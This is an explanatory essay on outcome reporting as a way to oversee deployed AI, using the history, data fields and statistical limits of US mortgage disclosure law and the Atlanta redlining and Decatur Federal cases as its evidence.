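# Mandatory outcome reporting for deployed AI systems: lessons from mortgage disclosure data

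## What outcome reporting is and how the mortgage disclosure law works

A regulator can look at how a company built an AI system or at what happens to the people on whom the company uses it. Mortgage lending offers about fifty years of experience with the second approach. Since 1975 a United States law, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), has made lenders report where they lend, and since 1990 it has made them report whom they turn down. Congress wrote the law with bank managers and loan committees in mind, but the problem was close to the one that AI now poses. Private firms were making many decisions about people by methods that outsiders could not inspect, and those people suspected that some of the decisions were unfair.

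Outcome reporting means a legal duty to report, in a standard form and at regular intervals, what a system's decisions or actions led to in use. A development audit examines how the system was built, including its data, training, internal tests and safeguards, and mostly takes place before release. Audits usually apply to the developer, which builds the system, and outcome reporting to the deployer, which uses it on or for the public. One organisation can be both, as when a bank trains its own credit model.

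A bank might buy an automated underwriting system, which is software that recommends whether to approve a mortgage application. In a development audit, the auditor would ask the software company which past loans it used to train the model, whether the inputs include a proxy for race, such as postal code, and how often the model misjudges applicants from different groups in the company's own tests. This audit can be done before anyone applies for a mortgage, and it doesn't cover what the bank does with the recommendations. Loan officers may overrule the software for some applicants and follow it for others, and the bank's customers may be very different from the people in the test data.

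In outcome reporting, the bank reports the results of its lending decisions. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply in a year, and the bank reports that it turned down 100 of the white applicants and 200 of the Black applicants. That gap of ten percentage points is a raw disparity, meaning the difference in outcomes between groups before accounting for anything else about their members. It reflects the combined effects of the software, the staff, the advertising and the mix of people who chose to apply, but it doesn't show which of these produced it. An auditor at the software company would never have seen the gap.

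### What lenders file and who sees it

HMDA grew out of a dispute over redlining, the practice of refusing or avoiding lending in a neighborhood because of who lives there. In the early 1970s, community groups in older city neighborhoods accused banks of taking local deposits and lending the money elsewhere. They tried to prove it with county property records, but these varied from place to place, which made their results easy to challenge. Both the lending industry and the federal bank regulators opposed the bill, according to Fishbein and Essene's history of the law, *The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act at Thirty-Five* (2010). It passed the Senate 47 to 45 and the House 177 to 147. The stated purpose of the original *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act* (U.S. Congress, 1975) was to give citizens and officials enough information to judge whether lenders were serving the housing needs of their communities.

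The duty now falls on banks, savings associations and credit unions, and on for-profit mortgage companies that take no deposits. A lender generally has to file only if it has an office in a metropolitan area and makes enough loans to meet a reporting threshold. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a joint body of the banking regulators, counted 4,782 reporting institutions for 2025 (FFIEC, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has run HMDA reporting since 2011, compared the filings with an independent sample of mortgages. Its *Report on the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act Rule Voluntary Review* (2023) estimated that between 93 and 97 percent of first-lien, fixed-sum home loans made from 2015 to 2019 appear in the data.

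Each lender keeps a register with one line per application, whether or not it leads to a loan. The lender must record one of five outcomes: it made the loan, it approved the application but the applicant did not take the loan, it refused, the applicant withdrew, or it closed the file as incomplete. Lenders also report loans they buy from others. The line also describes the loan (amount, type, purpose), the property (including its census tract, a small area that the Census Bureau draws for counting people) and the applicant (race, ethnicity, sex and income). Applicants state their own race and ethnicity. If someone applying in person declines to do so, the lender fills in the answer from appearance or surname. *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)* (2015), the CFPB rule that sets out the current form, has required lenders since 2018 to mark when they have done this.

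Lenders must submit each year's register by March 1 of the next year. The submission website checks the entries automatically, and examiners later test the filing's accuracy as part of supervision, which is routine inspection that does not require a complaint. The agency that sends the examiners depends on the type of lender. U.S. Congress' *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975* (1975), as amended through 2018, assigns banks to their usual regulators, credit unions to the National Credit Union Administration and other lenders to the housing department, and allows the CFPB to take the lead over all of them.

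The data are published soon after lenders file. Orrick's *CFPB announces 2025 HMDA mortgage lending data now available* (2026), a law firm's notice, dates the release of the 2025 registers to March 31, 2026, with some details altered or removed to protect applicants' privacy. That release included one combined file of every lender's register, according to CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available*. In June the FFIEC added summary reports and a national dataset fixed as of June 1. With the March release, a refusal from January 2025 became public about fourteen months after it happened, and one from late December about three months after. The largest lenders, those with at least 60,000 loans and applications in the previous year, also file quarterly, but only the agencies get this earlier look. Access is much better than in the first years, when a researcher had to visit a branch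 and pay for paper copies, one lender at a time.

### From neighborhood totals to individual records

The form has changed a good deal since 1975, so later evidence is hard to judge without knowing which version a researcher used.

| Data from | What lenders had to report | Question it made answerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Number and dollar value of loans made or bought, totalled by census tract | Where does this lender lend? |
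| 1990 | Every application and its result, with the applicant's race, sex and income | Whom does it turn down? |
| 2004 | The price of loans well above a market benchmark | Who pays more? |
| 2018 | Credit score, debt-to-income ratio, size of the debt against the home's value, interest rate, fees, reasons for refusal, and the automated underwriting system's result | How much of a gap do ordinary credit risks account for? |

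The 1990 change came from amendments that Congress passed in 1989. The 2004 prices came from a rule that the Federal Reserve, then in charge of HMDA, adopted in 2002. It required lenders to report prices only for expensive loans, meaning first mortgages with an annual rate at least three percentage points above that of a comparable Treasury security and second mortgages at least five points above. The 2018 fields came from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and from additions by the CFPB. They matter most for AI because they put a software recommendation in the same record as the lender's decision and the applicant's finances. Outsiders cannot make full use of them because the public file lacks some fields that federal agencies can see. Congress singled out credit scores as data that the CFPB must modify for privacy.

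The extra detail cost large lenders little. In its 2023 review, the CFPB estimated that the new requirements added about 47 cents per application for a typical large, automated lender that already reported, and about $42 for a typical small one. The total for the market was roughly $67 million in 2018.

Much of what people now remember HMDA for rests on individual records. The first fifteen years of data were tract totals, and Fishbein and Essene report that the many studies using them almost always found fewer loans in tracts with many minority or low-income residents. Federal banking agencies did not accept this as proof of redlining. A tract with few loans might be one where few people had applied, and the totals did not include applications. The best-known work of that period, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*'s 1988 series "The Color of Money", used these totals to compare neighborhoods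 of similar income and found lending in white ones at five times the rate in Black ones. It won a Pulitzer Prize and helped to change the law. But to learn whether lenders refused Black applicants more often, the newspaper had to use a freedom-of-information request to get rejection data from the savings-and-loan regulator's internal system. Those data showed that Black applicants were rejected about twice as often as white ones. When the Federal Reserve analysed the first application records under the amended law, covering 1990, it found that minority applicants were refused two to three times as often as white applicants with similar incomes.

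A little arithmetic shows why totals run out. Return to the bank that refuses 10 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants, and suppose that it treats people with heavy debts more strictly. Two quite different banks could report those same figures:

- At bank A, 200 of the white applicants and 600 of the Black applicants carry heavy debts. The bank refuses 30 percent of heavily indebted people and 5 percent of everyone else, whatever their race. White refusals come to 60 plus 40, or 100. Black refusals come to 180 plus 20, or 200.
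- At bank B, 200 applicants in each group carry heavy debts. The bank refuses 30 percent of the heavily indebted white applicants and 5 percent of the other white applicants, but 60 and 10 percent of the Black applicants in the same positions. White refusals again come to 100, and Black refusals to 120 plus 80, or 200.

Banks A and B have the same raw disparity. The residual disparity, which is the difference that remains after accounting for measured risk factors, is zero at bank A, but at bank B a Black applicant faces twice the risk of refusal at either level of debt. An analyst can't distinguish the two banks using totals by race, but can do so in a few minutes with one line of data per applicant.

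Totals broken down by race and debt level together would be enough in this toy example, but a regulator who collects totals has to choose the categories in advance. Five racial groups, five income bands, five debt bands and five credit-score bands make 625 cells for each lender, and most of a small lender's cells would be nearly empty. The explanation that matters may also lie in a field that nobody thought to include in the breakdown. With individual records, an analyst can choose the comparison later, once a suspicion has arisen or a lender has offered an excuse worth testing.

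A proposal for AI deployers to file "aggregate" outcome data would, read literally, copy HMDA as it was in 1975. The clause on race and income in the U.S. Congress's amended text still requires the number and dollar amount of loans and applications "grouped according to" those traits, which sounds like a table of totals. The line-by-line register that researchers value comes from a separate subsection, which Congress added in 1992, and the regulation sets its contents. A drafter who copied only the first clause would therefore get the weaker system. People usually prefer totals because of privacy concerns, which HMDA addresses by collecting full records, giving them to the agencies and publishing a trimmed version.

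### A reporting law that forbids nothing

HMDA sets no lending standards, so a bank that refused every Black applicant would comply fully if it reported each refusal accurately. The Act states that it is not intended to steer credit, and as Fishbein and Essene point out, it gives a rejected applicant no right to sue over a violation. HMDA supplies evidence for enforcing the laws against discrimination, chiefly the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of credit and has prohibited racial discrimination since 1976.

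After lenders began reporting price data, for example, the Federal Reserve ran a statistical screen over all reporting lenders and found about 260, or 2 percent, with significant racial or ethnic differences in pricing. It passed the list to other agencies. Where a pattern in the register looked serious, examiners could pull the loan files, which hold far more information, and look for the reason. By 2009 the banking agencies had referred more than 100 lenders to the Justice Department. An AI reporting duty would reproduce only the initial screening if it had no equivalent of those two statutes behind it and no examiners with a right to the files.

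Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and outcome data bear on them differently. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Loan officers at the imagined bank would be doing this if they overlooked a missing pay slip for white applicants but refused Black applicants over the same gap. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more without sufficient justification. Bank A above applies its debt rule evenly and its residual disparity is zero, but the rule could still have a disparate impact if heavy debt were a poor guide to who repays, because it would then be shutting out Black applicants for no good reason. An analyst who takes debt into account when measuring the disparity assumes that the rule is sound. The discussion of why lenders acted on the numbers covers how far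 American regulators still enforce disparate impact.

### Five measures for comparing the two methods

The simplest way to judge a method of oversight is to count the real harms it finds. That count means little without a denominator, the number of cases in which the harm could have occurred. Two hundred refusals might be alarming among 1,000 applicants but trivial among 100,000. HMDA data have included a denominator for refusals since 1990, because lenders report every application. The data don't include people whom a branch talked out of applying, so they provide neither a count nor a denominator for that harm.

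False alarms are a drawback of any screening method. A lender that looks bad in the figures but did nothing wrong still pays for the inspection and may lose its good reputation, a harm that Fishbein and Essene acknowledge. The Federal Reserve's screen does not provide a false-alarm rate, because the 260 lenders come from one year's data and the 100-odd referrals come from several years. A referral is also only a request for further investigation.

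Development audits have an advantage in speed, meaning the time between a harm and its discovery, because an auditor can in principle find a fault before the system is used on any applicant. Outcome reporting can reveal a harm only after it has affected some people. Under HMDA, the public then waits three months to more than a year for the data, and still has to analyse them.

The fourth measure is the ability to identify the cause of a problem. Fishbein and Essene compare HMDA to a thermometer rather than a diagnostic tool, because it detects a fever without identifying the illness. An auditor with access to the training data and the model should do better, at least when the cause lies in the software. The auditor may miss a cause that lies in how loan officers use the software.

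The last point of comparison is resistance to manipulation, or how hard it is for an organisation to look good without behaving well. Both methods can be manipulated. A developer that knows the audit's tests can tune its system to pass them. A lender can record a refusal as a withdrawal, discourage applicants it might refuse from applying, or keep its loan volume just under the reporting threshold.

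## What statistics allow outcome data to show

Even if every lender filed an honest and complete register, the figures would support only some conclusions. A gap between two groups can come from unfair treatment, chance, differences between the applicants, or the way people came to be included in the data. Statisticians have worked out fairly precisely when outcome data can distinguish these causes, and most of their findings apply to any system that makes many decisions about people.

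### How many cases it takes to see a gap

Imagine a lender that refuses 6 percent of its white applicants and 9 percent of its Black applicants in one year. Applicants vary from year to year, so even a lender with a single standard would rarely report identical rates. The two-proportion z-test compares the gap with the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

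Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The denominator, called the standard error, is the typical size of a gap due to chance. If the lender's underlying rates were equal, z would be above 2 or below −2 in only about one year in twenty.

Give this lender 4,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. The standard error is just under one percentage point and z is about 3.1, a result that chance would produce about twice in a thousand tries. Now keep the same rates but shrink the lender to 80 white and 20 Black applicants. The standard error grows to almost seven points and z drops to about 0.4, which is no evidence of anything. The rates now stand for about five refusals and two, and one more refused Black applicant would widen the gap by five points. (With so few refusals the formula itself is unreliable, and an analyst would use an exact calculation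 instead.)

American courts have adopted the test with a fixed cut-off. Bunting (2019), in *The Impact of Data Mining on Information Disclosure by Regulatory Agencies*, traces the cut-off to *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a 1977 hiring case. The Supreme Court set a threshold of two standard deviations, roughly a z of 2, above which the defendant must answer the claim. With the imagined lender's rates and mix of applicants, it takes about 2,100 applications for z to average 2, and even then the gap would exceed the threshold only about half the time. A lender with 100 applications a year would need two decades of records to reach that number. Pooling years or branches helps if the lender's standards stayed the same across them.

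At very large lenders, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 400,000 white and 100,000 Black applicants, refusal rates of 6.0 and 6.3 percent give a z of about 3.5, although the gap is a tenth as wide as before. A high z means only that chance is a poor explanation for the gap. *Anatomy of a Fair-Lending Exam* (Calem and Longhofer, 2000) reports that Federal Reserve examiners look for a gap that is large as well as statistically significant, because ordinary credit factors missing from HMDA data often account for small gaps.

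### Harms too rare to turn up in tests

Loan refusals are common, but many of the harms that people worry about with AI are rare. Under the rule of three, which is useful for rare harms, if a harm never occurs in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. If the harm has probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

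An auditor who runs 10,000 tests without a failure can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. If people then use the system 100 million times, there could still be up to about 30,000 failures. If the true rate is one in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1 percent chance of producing a failure, and the auditor would need three million tests for a 95 percent chance. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 100 failures.

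These magnitudes are realistic for language models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put typical safety tests at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They also offer developers a way around the problem. They measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each query, not only whether it gave one, because a query that nearly always gets a refusal may still get a harmful answer one time in several hundred. They then extended the trend among the ten most dangerous queries in the test set to larger numbers of queries.

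One method uses 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86 percent of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of trials, it underestimated the worst case about a third of the time. The method improves development audits, but it assumes that the test queries come from the same pool as the real ones, so it can't account for public uses that nobody thought to test.

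Those 100 harms in 100 million uses will appear in the data only if someone recognises and records them. A mortgage lender knows when it has refused an applicant, but a person who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect the advice with the illness. Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, advises readers of a trial with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

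If people report only a share r of harms, the rule of three's upper bound on the harm rate after n uses with no reports rises from 3/n to about 3/(r × n). If they report one harm in a hundred, 100 million uses without a report are still consistent with 300 harms. Usually nobody knows r, and it can change after a news story or a redesigned complaint form. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug-safety staff not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. HMDA avoids this problem for loan refusals because lenders report them whether or not anyone complains.

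### When one standard gives unequal results

Suppose a lender has many applicants from two groups, records every decision and knows each person's risk of default. It approves everyone with a risk below 10 percent and refuses everyone above it, regardless of group. The groups differ only in how their members are spread across three levels of risk.

| Risk of default | Share of group A | Share of group B | Decision |
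|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 40% | Approve |
| 8% | 10% | 20% | Approve |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | Refuse |

The lender refuses 20 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. An outsider who saw only those rates might well suspect bias against group B.

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at what happens after the lending decision, an approach called the outcome test. If a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, the members it approves should be unusually safe borrowers and default less often than borrowers from the other group. The test is attractive because it doesn't require the analyst to know everything the lender knew about each applicant, as *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains.

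The outcome test is also misleading in this example, but in the opposite direction. Of every 100 people in group A, the lender approves 70 at 1 percent risk and 10 at 8 percent, so approved borrowers default at a rate of (70 × 1% + 10 × 8%) / 80, or 1.9 percent. For group B the rate is (40 × 1% + 20 × 8%) / 60, or 3.3 percent. Becker's reasoning would suggest that the lender favors group B, while the refusal rates suggest bias against it. In fact, the lender has applied the same rule to everyone.

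Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a lender has a double standard depends on how it treats marginal applicants, the ones right at the cut-off. An average default rate also includes everyone who cleared the cut-off easily, and group A has more of those very safe borrowers. The legal scholar Ian Ayres described the problem in detail in 2002. Simoiu and colleagues later found signs of it in records of 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, where the outcome test measures how often police searches find contraband.

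Infra-marginality can also hide discrimination. Suppose that in both groups, half the people in the middle tier have a 7 percent risk of default and half have a 9 percent risk, and that the lender lowers its risk cut-off for group B to 8 percent. It now refuses half of group B, including people it would have approved had they belonged to group A. The remaining group B borrowers default at a rate of 2.2 percent, still above group A's 1.9 percent, so the outcome test again suggests leniency toward group B.

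Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, show that the two flawed comparisons are much more useful together. They prove that at least one of them must be correct, provided that the mix of the groups changes in a consistent direction as risk rises. The table meets this condition. If the groups are equally large, group B makes up 36 percent of the safest applicants and 67 percent of those at each higher risk level. So when a group is refused more often and defaults less often, the lender must be holding it to a higher standard. If the lender in the table approved group B only below 5 percent risk, it would refuse 60 percent of the group and see 1 percent of the remaining borrowers default. Both comparisons would then correctly indicate discrimination. The lender with the 8 percent cut-off would still go undetected, because its two comparisons disagree.

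The proof depends on the assumption about the mix. Simoiu and colleagues construct a case in which police search 71 percent of one group and find contraband in 39 percent of those searches, while the figures for a second group are 64 and 44 percent. The first group's higher search rate and lower rate of finding contraband both suggest that police are too ready to search it. But the same figures could arise from a lower bar for searching either group, depending on how easily officers can tell guilty drivers from innocent ones in each. Gaebler and Goel found that their assumption held approximately in four real datasets, including one from an online lending platform, although they could see repayment only for people who had received loans.

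HMDA data cover lending decisions but not repayment, so neither Becker's test nor the combined one can be run on them alone. An AI reporting scheme that covered only decisions would have the same limitation. For either test to work, a company that screens job applicants would have to report how the people it hired performed, as well as whom it rejected.

### Missing factors and missing people

A residual disparity is adjusted only for measured risk factors. If the lender uses a factor that is missing from the data, and that factor is more common in one group, the disparity will include its effect, a problem called omitted-variable bias. The Boston Fed study, described in a later section, was an attempt to deal with this bias by collecting the missing factors.

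Calem and Longhofer describe a real examination of a large bank, from the first HMDA screen to the conclusion. The Federal Reserve's screen matched minority applicants to white applicants with similar incomes and loan amounts. In one metropolitan area, the bank had refused minority applicants for ordinary home-purchase loans more than twice as often as the matched white applicants. Examiners then pulled 340 loan files and recorded 72 items from each. The bank had refused 30 of the 154 minority applicants and 13 of the 186 white applicants. After the examiners accounted for bankruptcies, debts, down payments and other factors, an otherwise typical minority applicant still had about a 7 percent chance of refusal, compared with less than 3 percent for a white applicant, a statistically significant difference.

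The examiners then read the files of all 43 refused applicants. The bank had turned down 20 of them mainly because the application was incomplete or the bank could not verify something in it. Many of the others had unpaid debts in collection, which the examiners' data, despite covering 72 items per applicant, had not separated from debts since paid. Incomplete files can themselves be a sign of discrimination, if staff chase missing documents harder for white applicants, but the examiners found no evidence of this. They concluded that there was no evidence of illegal discrimination, though this last step depended on their judgment. Chernin, Oka and Oswald (2025), writing for an economic consultancy in *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending*, still see a need for manual file review to confirm what the statistics suggest.

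An analyst without access to the loan files can estimate how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain a disparity. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), two economists at a bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, did this in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, using confidential HMDA records for 2018 and 2019. They considered a hypothetical factor as closely tied to race and to lenders' decisions as credit score is. Such a factor could explain some of the gaps in loan prices but not the gaps in approvals. The defense that the data are missing something is therefore weaker for approvals than for prices.

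Adding more factors to an analysis can hide discrimination. A study of redlining that controls for each applicant's neighborhood will find no racial gap, because redlining works by refusing certain neighborhoods. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose using all the available facts to estimate each person's risk and then comparing people at equal risk. A neighborhood then counts only to the extent that it helps predict default. When they applied the method to 2.2 million police stops in New York, they found racial gaps in searches substantially larger than those in a standard analysis that included every factor. For lending, the method again requires repayment data.

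Selection is a different problem because it concerns people who are missing from the data altogether. In the earlier example, a bank refuses 100 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants. If its staff talked 120 of those 200 Black applicants out of applying, the bank would report 880 Black applications and 80 refusals. That is a refusal rate of 9.1 percent, below the white rate of 10 percent. Just as many Black customers would go without a loan as before, but the reported disparity would now favor them.

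Selection affects HMDA records in several ways. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev cite a CFPB estimate that only about half of mortgage lenders report, though these tend to be the larger ones. In their data, 11.9 percent of applications had no information on race or ethnicity. At a lender that refuses one applicant in ten, such applications could outnumber refusals. Brokers also affect who applies. At the bank Calem and Longhofer studied, brokers supplied about half of the applications and seemed to hold back people who would not qualify, so 12 of the 14 brokered refusals were due to paperwork. The outcome test also has a selection problem, since a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of bias in LinkedIn's algorithms, notes the same limitation in hiring.

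### Totals that point the wrong way

Simpson's paradox is the reversal of a pattern when an analyst combines groups of cases. Here is an invented lender with two kinds of loan:

| Loan type | White applicants | Refused | Black applicants | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home purchase | 900 | 45 (5%) | 300 | 12 (4%) |
| Home improvement | 100 | 30 (30%) | 700 | 196 (28%) |
| Both together | 1,000 | 75 (7.5%) | 1,000 | 208 (20.8%) |

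The lender refuses Black applicants slightly less often than white applicants for each type of loan, but almost three times as often overall. This is because most Black applicants applied for home-improvement loans, which the lender often refuses regardless of race.

Overall refusal rates can also hide a harmful pattern. Another lender might refuse 5 percent of white applicants and 8 percent of Black applicants for purchase loans, and 30 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants for improvement loans. If half of its white applicants and nine in ten of its Black applicants want purchase loans, its overall refusal rates are 17.5 percent for white applicants and 11.2 percent for Black applicants. Someone who saw only those totals would have little reason to investigate, even though the lender refuses Black applicants more often for both types of loan.

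The Federal Reserve's screen guards against this by sorting applications by loan type, market, quarter and number of applicants before comparing them. But finer sorting leaves fewer people in each comparison, which makes z smaller. Statistics also cannot determine which way of sorting is right. If the first lender's staff had steered Black customers who wanted purchase loans toward improvement loans, the combined figure of 20.8 percent would be closer to the truth than the more reassuring figures in the rows above it.

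### Screening thousands of firms at once

When a regulator tests many lenders, some that don't discriminate will fail by chance. If none of the 4,782 institutions in the FFIEC count for 2025 discriminated and an agency tested each at the usual 5 percent level, about 239 would fail. The share of flags that are false depends on how many lenders do discriminate. Suppose a screen catches 80 percent of discriminating lenders and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. If 100 of the 4,782 discriminated, the screen would flag 80 of them along with 234 other lenders, so about three flags in four would be false. If 1,000 discriminated, about one flag in five would be false.

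Bunting screened HMDA data for 2012 to 2016 for possible redlining by comparing each lender's share of applications from mostly minority neighborhoods with the share at lenders of similar size. The screen covered about 17,500 pairings of a lender with a metropolitan area. Bunting then ran it on random data in which all lenders in an area had the same underlying rate, so every flag was false. The screen flagged about 62 percent of lenders in at least one area and one year in the real data. In the random data, it flagged between 18 and 32 percent, depending on the version of the test.

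Requiring a significant gap in all five years removed much of the noise. About 23 percent of lenders still failed this test on the real data, compared with none on random data that varied independently from year to year. But real lenders change slowly, so a chance oddity in their customer base may last. When Bunting made the random gaps persist perfectly, about 6 percent of lenders failed. Chance therefore explains only a minority of the failures on the real data. Bunting leaves open whether discrimination or some other feature of the mortgage market explains the rest.

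One remedy is a stricter cut-off. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent level by the number of tests, which for 4,782 lenders would raise the required z from about 2 to about 4.4. This would nearly always prevent any false alarms, but the lender with 5,000 applicants and a z of 3.1 would no longer be flagged. Bunting considers a different remedy, in which agencies limit what they publish and anyone who wants to sue must state a suspicion before seeing the data. This would stop people from searching the records for an outlier and then using the same records as proof. It would also exclude the journalists and community groups who have made the most public use of HMDA.

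A less drastic approach is to limit the share of false alarms among the firms flagged. For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (2021), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large companies. They assigned distinctively Black or white names at random, so omitted factors could not explain a gap in responses. With a limit of 5 percent on the share of false flags, they identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, of which about one might be innocent. These companies accounted for about 40 percent of the employer responses that Black applicants lost, and the rest were lost at companies the method did not flag.

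The same method flagged only one company for sex discrimination, even though gaps between men and women varied more across firms than racial gaps did. Fewer companies seemed to discriminate by sex, so any given flag was more likely to be false. A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), graded 97 of the employers by name and published the uncertainty alongside each grade. A regulator could publish AI outcome data in a similar form.

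### What this means for totals and individual records

Some of these problems call for individual records, while for others a table of totals does just as well.

| Problem | With totals for each group | With individual records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The z-test needs only applicants and refusals | The simple test gains nothing |
| Rare harms | A count and the number of uses give a rate | Analysts can see how each harm came about and remove duplicates |
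| Infra-marginality | Gaebler and Goel's test needs two rates per group | Analysts can compare people at equal risk, if the records include later results |
| Omitted variables | Analysts can adjust only for factors chosen in advance | They can adjust for any recorded factor |
| Selection | Missing people leave no trace | Withdrawn applications and blank fields give clues, but people who never applied stay invisible |
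| Simpson's paradox | Analysts can split the data only along lines chosen in advance | They can try any split |
| Many tests | Few comparisons keep false alarms down | More possible comparisons mean more false alarms |

An inexpensive reporting scheme could support Gaebler and Goel's test, which addresses infra-marginality. A deployer would need to report only four rates: how often it approved cases in each of two groups, and how often the approved cases in each group turned out well. HMDA data has dozens of fields per application but is not enough to run the test. The deployer would still have to track results after the decision, which may take years for a mortgage but only weeks for a fraud filter that blocks payments.

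Individual records make false alarms easier to produce. The income, debt and credit-score bands in the earlier example make 125 kinds of applicant. Comparing two racial groups within every kind at every lender would take almost 600,000 tests, and about 30,000 would fail by chance if every group had enough people to test. A regulator can avoid most of these false alarms by announcing a few main comparisons before the data arrive and using the full records only to follow up the lenders that fail them. The Federal Reserve's examiners worked in roughly this order, starting with a standard screen and opening the loan files last.

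## What the public mortgage records revealed and what they left out

The best-known use of HMDA data came before lenders had to report the applications they refused. Dedman's (1988) *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* series, *The Color of Money*, counted 109,000 home loans that banks and savings and loans made in metropolitan Atlanta from 1981 through 1986. The main comparison covered 64 middle-income neighborhoods (39 white, 14 Black and 11 integrated), to keep income from explaining the result. It also left out fast-growing areas, where new houses generate many loans. Lenders made 4.0 times as many loans per 1,000 single-family homes in the white neighborhoods as in the Black ones in 1984, 4.7 times in 1985 and 5.4 times in 1986.

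Bankers answered that Black neighborhoods had fewer home sales and produced fewer applications. Dedman checked the first explanation against 1986 property records for 16 of the neighborhoods and found it partly right, since homes in the white areas sold twice as often. But banks and savings and loans supplied 35 percent of the home loans in the white areas and only 9 percent in the Black areas, so the difference in sales couldn't explain the whole gap. The second explanation was much harder to check because only two of 88 institutions would disclose applications by race. One of them, Georgia Federal, had rejected 5 percent of its white applicants and 21 percent of its Black applicants in 1987.

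The records also covered only part of the market. In Atlanta's Cascade Heights neighborhood, 18 of the 20 home-purchase loans made in 1986 came from mortgage companies whose lending did not appear in the data. Congress extended HMDA to independent mortgage companies in 1989. Without that change, the records would now miss most home-purchase loans. Mortgage companies made almost two-thirds of them in 2025, according to *A Stagnant Mortgage Market, a Shrinking CRA* (2026), an analysis by the advocacy group NCRC.

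### From the newspaper to Decatur Federal

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta banks surprised to be focus of U.S. redlining probe* (1989) reported that the series had prompted the Justice Department to write to all 64 banks and savings and loans in the Atlanta area in April 1989. The department asked for five years of loan records, including the applications and credit reports that the newspaper had never seen. Bank regulators could have examined the same files at any time, but they had not referred a credit discrimination case to the department since 1978. Dedman found that they gave 98 percent of the country's institutions passing grades for serving their communities.

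In September 1992 the Department of Justice sued Decatur Federal, one of Atlanta's largest mortgage lenders. It was the department's first lawsuit accusing a mortgage lender of a pattern of discrimination. The complaint, *United States of America v. Decatur Federal Savings and Loan Association* (1992), gives three years of refusal rates. The last column shows the results of the z-test from the previous section.

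| Year | White applicants | Refused | Black applicants | Refused | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1,809 | 14% | 101 | 43% | 5.8 |
| 1989 | 2,436 | 9% | 194 | 38% | 8.2 |
| 1990 | 2,404 | 10% | 326 | 26% | 6.4 |

Chance could not plausibly explain gaps this large, but differences between the applicants might have, so investigators reviewed more than 4,000 loan files. The Department of Justice (1992) announced that race was still a significant factor in Decatur's decisions after investigators accounted for income, credit history and debts. The complaint alleged that Decatur had made exceptions to its standards for some white applicants but not for Black applicants. It also alleged that Decatur had drawn its official lending area largely along railway lines, leaving out more than 76 percent of the Black residents of Fulton County, which contains most of Atlanta.

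Decatur agreed to pay $1 million to 48 Black applicants whom it had refused between January 1988 and May 1992. It denied discriminating and said it had settled to avoid costly litigation, according to Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1992), so no court tested the evidence. The table implies about 200 refusals of Black applicants over the three years it covers. Even if all 48 people came from those years, fewer than one in four of the refused applicants received money. The settlement can't measure how many refusals were unfair, but the two numbers illustrate how much narrower a legal claim is than a raw disparity.

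Dedman had ranked lenders by the ratio of their lending in white areas to their lending in comparable Black areas. Decatur's ratio was 7 to 1, and three lenders had higher ratios, up to 14 to 1 at First Atlanta Bank. In American Banker's *The Loan Bias Accusation As a Learning Experience*, a former Decatur executive, Marian Mackle, suggested that investigators passed over other banks because those banks had too few Black applicants for a valid sample. If so, a lender could avoid such scrutiny by attracting hardly any Black applicants.

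Mackle also recalled that Decatur's regulator had praised it for having the fewest consumer complaints in the area. A refused applicant sees only one decision and may have no reason to suspect that the lender treats others better. Regulators who relied on complaints would have put Decatur near the bottom of their list of lenders to investigate.

The lending gap in Atlanta persisted after the publicity. Wyly and Holloway (1999) repeated the comparison with data for 1992 to 1996 and found that banks and savings institutions made 4.2 times as many conventional home-purchase loans per owner-occupied home in middle-income white neighborhoods as in middle-income Black ones. The ratio had been 5.2 a decade earlier.

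### Refusal rates from 1990 to the latest release

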